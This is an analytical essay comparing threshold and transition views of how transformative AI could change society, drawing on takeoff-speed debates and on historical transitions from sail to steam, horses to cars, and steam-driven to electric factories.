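# Transformative AI: a single event or a gradual change in society's systems?

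## Two views of how AI could transform society

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that affects society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People who expect it disagree about how the change will happen. Some hold a threshold view. They expect the decisive change to come when AI reaches a particular level of capability, such as the ability to improve itself without human help, and they think the world beyond that level will look very different from the world just short of it. Others hold a transition view. They expect AI to reorganise institutions, infrastructure and everyday practice over time and from field to field, as electricity and the car did. The disagreement affects whether making AI safe calls for preparation at the few companies that might cross the threshold or for work in many places.

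### What counts as transformative

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI in two ways. He was then at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that was about to make the risks of AI a priority, and he wanted a term for the size of AI's effect that left aside whether machines would ever have humanlike minds. His rough definition, given above, is AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves much to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in several ways. It could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing another technology that then drives such a transition. It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, at roughly the cost of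 employing people. Or it could be a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of the transition.

The rough definition is about effects and the detailed one is mostly about capabilities, and Karnofsky noted that neither strictly implies the other. Much of the later argument is about this difference. A machine that can do half the world's paid work meets the capability test on the day it first runs, but it has the effect only when employers buy it, courts decide who is liable for its mistakes, and the people it displaces either find something else to do or fail to.

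Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be a looser term than artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, and superintelligence means one that far exceeds people in nearly every domain. AI could transform the world without being either, for instance by speeding up a few important sciences while staying poor at everything else. But its effects would have to be very large to qualify. Open Philanthropy later published a short note to stress that it had in mind a much larger change than people usually mean by a "transformative technology" or a "4th industrial revolution".

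Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, treat practical irreversibility as the core feature of transformative change. A change is practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available afterwards. They then consider how broad and how extreme the change is. Nuclear weapons permanently changed warfare but had little effect on most of daily life, so AI with similar effects would be "narrowly transformative". Electricity and the internal combustion engine affected almost every part of life, but only the agricultural and industrial revolutions were also extreme enough to change the long-run trends in human wealth and wellbeing. They reserve the label "radically transformative" for AI on that scale, which is the level that Karnofsky's definition corresponds to.

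A change can become irreversible suddenly or gradually. After 1945, nobody could erase the knowledge of how to build an atomic bomb. Electricity became irreversible gradually, as hospitals, trade and households came to depend on it, until removing it would have killed a great many people. No one could name the day on which that became true. Economists call this lock-in, meaning that past investment, rules and habits make an arrangement hard to leave. The QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, is a harmless example. The fact that a change cannot be undone is therefore not by itself evidence that it came from crossing a threshold.

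The history of the agricultural and industrial revolutions doesn't settle the question either. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that any single technology has ever caused radical change by itself. Clusters of technologies, together with other social factors, seem to have caused it. Yet they also observe that each revolution appears to have started from one critical advance, the domestication of plants for the agricultural and steam power for the industrial. AI is hard to compare with these advances because it is less a single technology than a method that produces a cluster of them.

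### The two views at their strongest

The threshold view goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s, and its best-known modern holders are Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They argue that because AI research is intellectual work, an AI that is good enough at it can build a better AI, which can then build a better one still. Once AI reaches that level, progress no longer has to wait for people and may keep accelerating by itself, in what Good called an intelligence explosion. Human evolution is a rough precedent, since human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans built civilisations. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) adds that people can copy a program exactly, including its memories, so one system that reaches the critical level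 can soon become a million. Another version of the view, in the essay *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that today's large language models will not grow into superintelligence but a different, more brain-like design will. If so, the smooth progress of current systems is a poor guide to what comes after them. The essay estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance assume the smooth path.

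The transition view has a more scattered set of supporters. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects depend on its adoption. Scholars of past changes in energy and transport supply much of the theory. On this view, a technology changes a society only as people rebuild their work, laws and habits around it, and better technology can speed that up only so much. The technology itself also usually arrives gradually. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, observed that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI first, and that version would already be powerful enough to remake the economy and the military balance. On this account, the world will have changed so much before anyone reaches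 the supposed AGI threshold that earlier worries about crossing it will have assumed a different world.

Supporters of the transition view disagree about how large the effects will be. Genewein and colleagues interpret the "normal technology" position as predicting effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, which would be too small to meet Karnofsky's definition. Someone can accept Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how technologies spread and still expect AI to have much larger effects.

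Christiano thinks the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds very powerful AI, and this seems right. If somewhat weaker AI is about as useful for office work as a chimpanzee, little will change until very powerful AI arrives, and then nearly everything will. If the weaker AI is about as useful as a mediocre employee who can work around the clock, the change will begin long before then. Christiano objects to the chimpanzee comparison because evolution did not select chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas companies select AI systems for usefulness at every step. He grants that technologies sometimes improve suddenly, and names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule that progress is gradual.

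### Niche, regime and landscape

The transition view takes much of its vocabulary from transition studies, especially the multi-level perspective, a theory of how societies replace one way of meeting a need with another. For example, for most of the twentieth century, people in most countries paid in shops with cash. This system included coins and notes, tills, cash machines, armoured vans, laws about legal tender, staff who could count change, and the habit of checking one's pocket before leaving the house. Transition scholars call such an established combination a regime. Its parts reinforce one another. A shopkeeper who gives up the till loses the customers who carry only cash, and customers carry cash because shopkeepers have tills.

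New ways of paying first developed in niches, protected or specialised settings where a technology can improve before it is ready to compete. A city bus network is one example. Fast boarding matters most there, the operator can install the same card reader on every vehicle, and regular passengers soon learn to use it. Niche and regime both sit within the landscape, the surroundings that no single actor controls, such as demography, geopolitics or, in this case, a pandemic that made people reluctant to handle coins. A transition happens when the levels reinforce one another. Here, the card readers already worked and the banks already wanted to close branches when the pandemic added pressure to change. Once the cash machines are gone, going back is expensive, and the new arrangement has itself become a regime.

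*From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026), a review of how different sciences describe sudden and systemic change, notes that the multi-level perspective relies mostly on metaphor and case studies and has no formal model that could forecast when a new regime will replace the old one. Its more modest use in thinking about AI is to draw attention to infrastructure, such as tills and armoured vans, that a chart of model capabilities leaves out.

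The word "regime" can also confuse, because ecologists and transition scholars use it differently. In ecology, a regime shift is an abrupt and persistent change in a whole ecosystem, and the textbook case is a shallow lake. In clear water, plants on the lake bed hold down the sediment and keep algae in check, which keeps the water clear. Murky water blocks the light those plants need to grow back, so it stays murky. Fertiliser washing in from farms may make little visible difference for years before the lake suddenly turns murky. Cutting the fertiliser back to its old level may not be enough to restore the lake, and managers may also have to rearrange the food web, remove phosphorus-laden mud or change the water level. Transition scholars use "regime change" to mean the reorganisation of something like cash payment or coal power, which may take decades. "Gradual regime shift" is therefore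 nearly a contradiction in ecology but an ordinary phrase in energy policy, and it makes sense for AI only in the transition scholars' sense.

Even in lakes, the sudden flip described in textbooks does not always happen. Krueger and colleagues cite work in which algae increased in line with nutrients over several years. More broadly, they find that abruptness and irreversibility often occur separately. Water freezes abruptly but can thaw, while a neighbourhood, a forest or an electricity grid can change irreversibly in small steps.

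### Gradual does not mean slow

Arguments about how AI will transform society often treat three separate questions as one: whether AI capability grows continuously or in jumps, whether its effects on society arrive slowly, and whether there is one change or many.

Continuity and speed are the two ideas people confuse most. The post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes them. Progress is discontinuous if capability, or its rate of growth, jumps to a new level, and it is fast if the curve is steep, which doesn't require a jump. Suppose a quantity doubles in eight years, then in four, then two, then one, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity itself. The curve has no jumps, but the doublings add up to 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 16 years, by which time the quantity would be infinite.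 In practice, something would run out first. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only a little higher than its neighbour a millimetre away but the slope is still very steep. He was discussing a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

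A "takeoff" is the passage from AI with a small influence on the world to AI with an overwhelming one. Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four years must end before the one-year doubling starts, because any one-year doubling also falls within a four-year period in which output doubles. Doubling in four years takes annual growth of about 19%, and doubling in one year takes 100%. The world economy now grows at about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore bring several years of growth at a rate no large economy has sustained, before growth sped up further. Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and, according to AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, "moderate" for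 one lasting months or years.

A comment under the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, considers AI that substitutes perfectly for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If human output is 1 and AI output triples every year, the total first doubles within a single year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. In the four years before that, AI output grew from 1/81 to 1, which almost doubled the total, and ordinary human growth supplies the rest. This takeoff therefore only just counts as slow. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the total would first double in a year when AI output went from an eighth of human output to ten eighths, with almost no extra growth beforehand, and the takeoff would count as fast. The commenter had given fast takeoff a 30% chance in the original essay and now put it at 40–50%.

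The historical record mostly fits Christiano's pattern. AI Impacts looked for periods in which world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a span four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Every later doubling, including those during the industrial revolution, followed a slower one of that kind. Estimates of output in 4000 BC are little better than educated guesses. Both exceptions occurred while farming was spreading, which slightly weakens the case for gradual change.

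A more serious problem with the definition is that it measures effects, though people often cite it as if it measured capability. AI raises world output only when people use it. If capability rose smoothly but companies took ten years to adopt each generation of AI, weak AI would not have time to double the economy before strong AI arrived. The takeoff would then be fast in Christiano's sense because adoption was slow. Yudkowsky's view is broadly similar. He expects growth to stay at an ordinary few per cent until a superintelligence ends human control. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents Christiano as heir to the economist Robin Hanson's case for gradual change, but reports that he gave fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

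### One change or many

AI may not transform every field at once. It has already transformed chess, where people first outplayed machines, then for some years a person working with a program could beat either alone, and now the person adds nothing. Other fields may go through these stages at different times, stop partway, or skip the middle one. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from this unevenness and sketches three possible orders of events. In the first, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off an intelligence explosion in a world much like today's. In the second, AI agents drive growth across the economy for years before any intelligence explosion, making some people enormously rich and putting many out of work. In the third, AI first changes how people find information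 and make decisions together, so that society meets later shocks either much wiser or badly misled.

Forethought also gives the strongest argument for considering only the sudden explosion: AI may progress too quickly for weaker systems to spread, and people who prepare for that scenario may have unusual influence because so few others will. Forethought doesn't find this compelling. It argues that today's systems already look close to the kind that could change a good deal, and that technologies seldom make large jumps.

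Krueger and colleagues describe a model from physics in which a bundle of fibres bears a growing load. Each fibre has its own breaking point and passes its share of the load to the rest when it snaps. If all the fibres are equally strong, the failure of the first few can bring down the whole bundle without warning. If their strengths vary widely, damage builds up gradually with no single observable threshold, even though each fibre breaks at a sharp one. Fields of work such as radiology, translation and accountancy may similarly each have a point at which reorganising around AI suddenly becomes worthwhile. Whether society went through one break or a long transition would then depend on how far apart those points were. People who hold the threshold view in effect expect AI research to be a fibre that carries so much of the load that the others cannot outlast it. The comparison has limits,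 and Krueger and colleagues warn against applying a result from one system to another without checking that the assumptions still hold.

*From AGI to ASI*, a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, cautiously favors the view that AI would bring many changes rather than one. It defines AGI as a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms very large groups of experts on virtually everything. The paper considers it implausible that progress would stop exactly at the human level. If progress continues, the paper suggests, the arrival of AGI could prove not to be a single step change, and it might be more accurate to expect a series of transformative changes from breakthroughs across many areas of science and technology.

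One of their arguments doesn't depend on AI improving. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years, $15,000 in eight, and a little under $1,000 in ten. A capability that a single laboratory gains on one day would reach governments, then companies, then almost anyone as the price fell, and it could have different effects at each price.

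This is a reason to doubt that the change will come in a single step, but it gives little reason to expect slow change. Genewein and colleagues think the world could reach AGI and then superintelligence within a decade or two, and they do not rule out an intelligence explosion that would make this much faster. A series of transformations within a few years might feel much like a single transformation to the people living through it.

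### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence for a threshold would be a discontinuity, or sudden jump in progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by the number of years it would have taken at the earlier rate. If a score has been rising by five points a year and a new system raises it by fifty at once, the jump equals ten years of progress. The essay finds no convincing argument that a large jump is more likely in AI than in technologies generally, where such jumps are extremely rare, though it calls the question open. A jump would be the strongest evidence if both the measure and the level of capability at which it occurred had been specified in advance, because with enough measures to pick from, one can always find a jump somewhere.

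A smooth curve would not refute the threshold view, however, since self-improvement could steepen the curve without causing a sudden jump. The feedback loop Good described is at work if each generation of AI shortens the time needed to develop the next while the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stay the same, and it is weak or absent if progress still depends on adding more of both.

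Ordinary growth figures do little to distinguish the two views. Yudkowsky expects an unremarkable economy until very late, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect one because adoption takes time, so a year of 3% growth is consistent with both. A year of 19% growth would support Christiano's picture and count against both Yudkowsky's and any version of the transition view that relies on slow adoption.

The transition view is easier to test by comparing fields. Anyone with a subscription gets the same model on the same day. If programmers reorganise their work around it within a year while hospitals take ten, the difference must come largely from the hospitals' liability rules, record systems, training and habits, along with whatever the model still does badly at the bedside. If instead every field changed soon after the model could do its work, whatever its rules and habits, the regime would explain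 very little. The transition view would also gain support if AI well short of any proposed threshold had already produced changes that nobody could practically reverse.

Older technologies provide evidence that AI cannot yet provide, because their transitions are over and historians can date both the inventions and their effects. If a machine improved steadily for decades while older methods remained in use, and then replaced them quickly, supporters of each view would have part of that history to explain.

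## From sailing ships to steamships, and from horses to cars

Robert Fulton started the first commercially successful steamboat service in 1807, but steamers did not make up half of Britain's merchant fleet until 1883. The car took over much faster, with the number of motor vehicles in the United States growing from about 8,000 in 1900 to nearly 27 million in 1930. The Dutch innovation scholar Frank Geels turned both changes into standard cases for the multi-level perspective, the theory of niches, regimes and landscapes. *Technological transitions as evolutionary reconfiguration processes* (Geels, 2001) covers British shipping from 1780 to 1900. A journal version appeared in 2002, and his longer study of the car, which spans 1860 to 1930, appeared in 2005.

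### Steam began by helping sail

Fulton's boat, the Clermont, carried passengers on the Hudson River at about five miles an hour. The river suited a weak engine because it had little wind for sails and no towpaths for horses, the roads nearby were bad, and wood for fuel was cheap along its banks. In Britain, Henry Bell opened a passenger service on the Clyde in 1812, and steam tugs soon pulled large sailing ships in and out of port. The tugs made sailing ships more useful, because a captain no longer had to wait for the right wind to get to sea.

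Steam was much harder to use on the ocean, because a steamer on a long voyage had to carry so much coal that little room remained for cargo. The Savannah, a sailing ship with an added steam engine, crossed the Atlantic in 1819, but later pioneers struggled to fund more attempts.

Mail gave ocean steamers their first reliable income. A letter sent by sailing ship between London and America took about two months each way, so a merchant could not act on a change in prices across the ocean until at least four months after it happened. From 1838 the British government paid steamship companies to carry mail on chosen routes. Mail between London and Bombay had taken 108 days on average under sail, but by 1840 it took 39 days by rail, steamship and an overland crossing of Egypt. The subsidies let steamships improve in a protected niche long before they could compete for ordinary freight.

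The engineering problems were connected. Paddle wheels lost contact with the water in rough seas, so builders tried screw propellers. The screws shook wooden hulls apart, which was a reason to build in iron. Iron disturbed the compass, a problem that had no proper correction until 1855. Geels reports that the compound engine, which uses the same steam twice, could cut fuel use by 60%. But salt from seawater clogged it until engineers built condensers that kept the seawater away from the steam. Boilers ran at about 5 pounds per square inch in the 1830s and 70 by the mid-1870s.

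Safety rules for iron ships lagged behind their construction. Some early iron vessels capsized at launch because their builders still followed rules meant for wooden ships, and one company kept its fleet upright by building a brick wall along the bottom of each hull. Lloyd's Register, which classified ships for insurers, recognised an iron steamer in 1837 but issued no construction rules for iron ships until 1855. As experience accumulated, insurers cut their premiums on screw-driven ships from 4% to 1.25% during the 1850s.

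### Each route had its own turning point

Geels gives the size of the British merchant fleet in thousands of net tons, from which the steam shares follow.

| Year | Sail | Steam | Steam share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 2,436 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1840 | 2,680 | 88 | 3% |
| 1860 | 4,204 | 454 | 10% |
| 1880 | 3,851 | 2,724 | 41% |
| 1900 | 2,096 | 7,208 | 77% |
| 1920 | 584 | 10,777 | 95% |

Between 1840 and 1860, Britain added about four times as much sailing tonnage as steam tonnage. Trade was growing so quickly that sailing ships could lose market share without carrying less cargo. The amount of goods carried by sea rose sevenfold between 1840 and 1887, and sailing ships carried most of the early increase.

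Coal consumption limited the distance over which a steamer could beat a sailing ship. That limit was about 500 miles in 1855, 3,000 in 1865, 5,000 in 1875 and 13,500 in 1895, enough to reach San Francisco. Within a single market, the change could be abrupt. Steamers carried 45% of European emigrants in 1863 and 81% in 1866. Shipping therefore behaved much like the bundle of unequal fibres that Krueger and colleagues describe, since individual markets could switch to steam suddenly but did so at different times over about forty years.

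In 1866 Alfred Holt's Agamemnon, whose compound engine helped it burn 40% less fuel than earlier steamers, began competing with the fast sailing clippers that brought tea from China. Seventeen years later, nearly half of Britain's tonnage was still under sail. So even if this single advance lay behind most of the shift to steam, as someone with a threshold view could argue, the shift was still gradual.

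Part of the delay came from the infrastructure steamers needed. The Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, shortened the route to Asia but had too little wind for sailing ships. Steam's share of British tonnage rose from 16.6% in 1869 to 31.3% in 1874. On other routes, companies first had to set up coaling stations, and the route to Australasia had so few suitable sites that steamship services there were held back for years. Larger ships also needed deeper harbours and longer locks, and were too expensive to leave waiting while dockers unloaded them by hand. British ports spent an estimated £159 million on their facilities between 1850 and 1914.

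Sailing ships also improved. Iron hulls held more cargo, and new machinery let a ship sail with about 30% of its former crew. Better charts of winds and currents cut the voyage from England to Australia from 125 days to 92. Owners moved their ships into bulk cargoes such as wheat, jute and fertiliser, for which low cost mattered more than speed. These changes kept sail dominant for more than a decade after 1870.

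The Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was a clear discontinuity in ship size. It was six times larger than other ships of its time, partly because it had to carry enough coal to steam to Australia and back without refuelling. It never made money, because there were too few passengers, too little cargo and too few docks that could take it.

Countries with access to much the same engines switched to steam at different speeds. By 1900 steam made up 77% of Britain's tonnage, 69% of Germany's, 51% of France's and 33% of Norway's. Norway reached 85% by 1920. Engine capability alone cannot explain a gap that wide. Some of the difference must reflect the routes and cargoes each country specialised in.

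Steamships eventually helped change society far beyond shipping. Relative to other prices, freight rates in 1910–14 were about a quarter of their 1830 level. From the 1860s, cheap American and Russian grain lowered food prices in Europe, which hurt farmers. Refrigerated ships brought frozen meat from Australia and Latin America to people who had rarely been able to afford meat. But some changes that people might credit to steam came earlier. American sailing packets offered fixed departure dates from 1818, and professional shipowners appeared before steamers became important in ocean shipping.

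Geels generalizes from this history that a new technology moves through a series of niches, often starts as an addition to the old technology, and breaks through in a market that is already growing. He doesn't claim that every transition begins with many small changes. With the jet engine, one component came first, and aircraft, runways, maintenance and air traffic control then changed around it. This case is closer to the threshold view, though the surrounding changes still took years.

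### What prepared the way for the car

Geels places the car at the opposite extreme from the jet engine. In the early 1890s the safety bicycle, which had wheels of equal size and a chain drive, got people used to travelling privately over long distances. Through the Good Roads Movement, American cyclists campaigned for smoother roads. Bicycle makers developed pneumatic tyres and light steel frames, and their workshops trained many of the mechanics who later built cars.

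Electric trams, which spread through American cities in the same decade, let people live further from work. Suburban residents began to see streets mainly as a way to get somewhere, while people in older districts also used them as markets and playgrounds. City governments, which had larger budgets and wanted faster traffic, took over control of the streets from local residents. Tram companies built amusement parks at the ends of their lines to fill seats at weekends, and people got into the habit of taking outings, which they later took by car.

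Horses, meanwhile, were expensive to feed and stable, they filled the streets with manure, and growing cities had more of them every year. People looked for alternatives without knowing which would succeed. American manufacturers made about 4,200 cars in 1900, and both steam and electric models outsold petrol ones. Wealthy owners raced cars in the 1890s and toured the countryside in them in the early 1900s. Both uses favoured petrol cars, which could go further between stops.

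Ford introduced the Model T in 1908 at $850. The company's moving assembly line, started in 1913, cut the time to assemble a chassis from about twelve and a half hours to an hour and a half, and the car's price fell below $300 in the 1920s. Geels calls the Model T a stimulus around which the other elements crystallised. Better roads and suburbs made a cheap car more useful, but they might have led only to more trams and bicycles if no such car had been available.

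### How quickly cars replaced horses

US registration records and farm censuses give these approximate numbers.

| Year | Registered motor vehicles | Horses and mules on farms |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 8,000 | 21.5 million |
| 1910 | 470,000 | 24 million |
| 1920 | 9.2 million | 25 million |
| 1930 | 26.7 million | 19 million |
| 1940 | 32.5 million | 14 million |
| 1950 | 49 million | 8 million |

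The number of vehicles doubled about every 21 months in the first decade of the century and every 28 months in the second. Once the car took hold, it went from a luxury to an ordinary possession within a decade. In 1910 there was roughly one car for every 44 households. By 1920 there was one for every three, and by 1930 there were three for every four.

The number of horses fell first in towns, while the number on farms kept rising. There were about three million horses off farms in 1910 and fewer than two million in 1920. Farmers kept theirs for ploughing until tractors became cheap and versatile enough, and many families owned both a car and a team of horses. The total number of horses in 1920 therefore showed hardly any sign of a transition that was already well under way in the cities.

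### How driving became safer

In 1921, the first year with a reliable national rate, about 24 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. The rate fell to 15 in 1930, 11 in 1940, 7 in 1950 and 5 in 1960. By 2014 it was about 1.1, less than a twentieth of the 1921 rate, though it rose to 1.4 in 2021. Total deaths rose from about 13,000 in 1921 to a peak of nearly 55,000 in 1972, because people drove so much more.

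No single invention or law produced this improvement. The table starts in 1913, when the United States passed a million registered vehicles.

| Measure | First US use | Wider adoption | Years after 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | 1903, Massachusetts and Missouri | Every state by 1954 | 41 |
| Driving test | 1908, Rhode Island | Every state by 1959 | 46 |
| Electric traffic lights | 1914, Cleveland | National manual for signs and signals, 1935 | 22 |
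| Compulsory liability insurance | 1927, Massachusetts | Second state, New York, 1957 | 44 |
| Federal safety standards for new cars | 1968 | Nationwide from the start | 55 |
| Compulsory seat-belt use | 1984, New York | 49 states by 1995 | 82 |

Early licences were often little more than a tax receipt. South Dakota, the last state to require a licence, did not test new drivers for another five years. Traffic rules changed who could use the street and how. In the 1920s, motor clubs campaigned to make pedestrians cross at marked places, and Los Angeles adopted a strict ordinance in 1925. People who had always walked where they liked could now be at fault for "jaywalking".

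The courts expanded manufacturers' duties to the public. In 1916, New York's highest court held in *MacPherson v. Buick* that a carmaker could be liable for negligence to a driver who had bought the car from a dealer. Donald MacPherson had been hurt when a defective wooden wheel collapsed. Another 52 years passed before a federal appeals court held, in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), that a manufacturer must also take reasonable care to design a car that protects people in a crash. Meanwhile, engineers were separating opposing lanes and removing junctions, most visibly on the interstate highways that Congress funded from 1956.

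Until the 1960s, officials and carmakers mostly blamed crashes on bad driving. Ralph Nader, a lawyer, attacked that view in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and Congress passed a national vehicle safety law the next year. The first standards took effect in 1968 and required seat belts in new cars. But in the early 1980s only about one driver in seven wore a belt, and use rose substantially only after states began to require it.

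The death rate fell by 77% between 1921 and 1966, before any federal crash standard, although it had begun to rise in the five years before Congress acted. It then fell by about 80% between 1966 and 2014. Neither fall measures the effect of a particular policy, since medicine, roads and drivers' experience improved throughout. But the early fall shows that scattered local measures and practice can achieve a good deal, and the later one suggests that much of the remaining danger was avoidable.

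Britain began with strict regulation. An act of 1865 limited steam-powered road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. In 1896 Parliament raised the limit for light vehicles to 14 miles an hour. Britain required no driving test until 1935. The early rules were written for slow, heavy machines quite unlike the cars that later caused most of the deaths.

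### Criticisms of the theory, and Geels's replies

Both histories fit the multi-level perspective well, and critics think they fit too easily. *Rethinking the multi-level perspective of technological transitions* (Genus and Coles, 2008) objects that the perspective's supporters mostly study completed changes, whose winner they already know. A historian who knows that the car won will look for whatever helped it and call that preparation for the car. A historian whose account stopped in 1900 could equally describe the bicycle as a transition of its own.

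Geels's own work contains an example of what such a selection leaves out. Engineers in France developed fuel cells for electric vehicles in the mid-1970s with institutional support, but their coalition gradually fell apart. Early on, this niche might have looked as promising as subsidised mail steamers did. Sorrell (2017), in *Explaining sociotechnical transitions*, adds that researchers typically study one case at a time, mainly from secondary sources. In the journal version, he also objects that they give too much weight to intangible rules and tend to use the theory to guide a story instead of testing a causal explanation.

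The boundaries between levels are also unclear. Geels counts the Suez Canal as part of the landscape, which is supposed to be beyond any actor's control, but a company raised the money and dug it. He puts infrastructure in the regime but also lists highways and electricity networks as part of the landscape. "Pressure from the landscape" explains very little if an analyst can choose the level after seeing what happened.

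Other critics said that the theory neglected power. Geels explains the change from sailing ships to steamships mainly through markets and technologies, and he acknowledges that he says little about how people and organisations interacted. This omission matters in a case like the campaign against jaywalking, because calling the campaign an adjustment of the regime obscures that motorists took space from pedestrians.

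Geels and Schot (2007) responded to earlier criticism by describing four pathways a transition can take. An outside technology may replace the old one, established firms may gradually adapt, new components may slowly rearrange the system, or the old system may break down before a new one forms. This corrected the impression that every transition consists of a small newcomer displacing a dominant incumbent. It also made the theory harder to refute, because a history that doesn't fit one pathway may well fit another.

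In 2011 Geels answered seven criticisms of the framework, including those about agency, vague regimes and the use of the landscape as a catch-all for whatever the other levels could not explain. He defended the framework as a guide to asking good questions that still depends on the analyst's judgment. This is a reasonable defence of using it to study history, but in making it he largely concedes the criticism about prediction. When he reviewed the debate again in 2019, he could cite a growing body of work on politics, public argument and the behaviour of established firms.

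Wesche and Hendriks (2026), in *Understanding Sustainability Transitions*, describe how the theory has changed since. Scholars now distinguish the system (tangible things such as power stations) from the regime (the rules and institutions around them), although many still use "regime" more broadly. They also consider it unusual for one technology simply to replace another. These changes address the complaints about agency and definitions better than the complaint about hindsight. Computer models have reproduced the shifts from sail to steam and from horses to cars, but their builders adjusted the rules and parameters for each case.

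### Judging a transition before it is over

German electricity is a harder test because the transition is unfinished. Renewables supplied 3.6% of the country's electricity in 1990 and 44.6% in 2022. In 1994 Angela Merkel, then environment minister, thought they were unlikely ever to exceed 4%. A 1990 law already required utilities to buy renewable power at 90% of the retail price, but few people expected much from it. It had passed almost by accident while the government was busy with reunification. In the mid-2000s the largest utilities were still investing in new coal and gas plants.

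Wesche and Hendriks rightly find that this history matches the theory's phases and levels very well, but much of the match depends on events that nobody using the theory in 1994 could have foreseen, including the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 and how quickly solar panels became cheap. An observer who knew the theory would have had good reason to doubt Merkel's ceiling, since the law had given wind power a protected market and attracted new investors, but could not have predicted whether the share would reach 10% or 50%. A small share is weak evidence either way, since steam had only 4.7% of British tonnage in 1850 and the French fuel cells never reached that share.

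The theory is more useful for conditional predictions. In 1870, someone could have predicted that steamers would not take over the Australian route until coaling stations were built, and then checked. More broadly, Wesche and Hendriks report that solar panels and electric cars, which need no overhaul of the existing system, have spread quickly, while car sharing and whole-house renovation have stayed small. This pattern could have turned out otherwise, so it has more predictive content than the general claim that the levels interact. For a technology still in its niche, it suggests asking how much of the existing system people would have to rebuild before they could use it.

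## Electric factories and changes of fuel

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and an American factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. Yet electric motors did not supply half the power in the country's factories until the late 1910s, and factory productivity growth did not speed up until the 1920s. The economist Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator). He was responding to the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and he argued that electricity had once looked just as disappointing.

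The details come largely from the energy analyst Warren Devine. In *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), he used engineering journals and society meetings of the period to find out what factory owners did with their motors.

### Replacing the steam engine

A steam-powered factory usually had one engine. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts, and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, the entire factory could stop.

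The first owners to electrify usually replaced the steam engine with a large motor and left everything else alone. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, which could get cheap power from a dam upriver, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Small workshops could also save money by buying power from a central station, because small steam engines used so much coal. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* reports that an engine of 5 to 10 horsepower burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while a very large one could run on 1.5. A big factory with a good engine had much less to gain. Its new motor would have to turn the same shafts and belts, which by contemporary estimates took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

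During the 1890s some factory owners began dividing their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, so a department with no work could switch its shaft off. Factories that changed from steam to this "group drive" typically used 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product. Even at the top of both ranges, the saving was less than 1% of total costs, which gave owners little reason to switch quickly just to save coal.

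### A motor on every machine

The larger gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Because machines didn't have to line up with shafts, owners could arrange them in the order the work passed through them. Overhead cranes could reach parts of the factory that belts had blocked. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories with skylights. Workers could change a machine's speed without leaving it to shift a belt, and a broken motor stopped one machine instead of a whole room. A growing company could add a department without rehanging shafts.

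In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. People whose projects worked are more likely to speak at engineering meetings, so the typical gain was probably smaller. But the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works was so sure of the benefits that he said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts.

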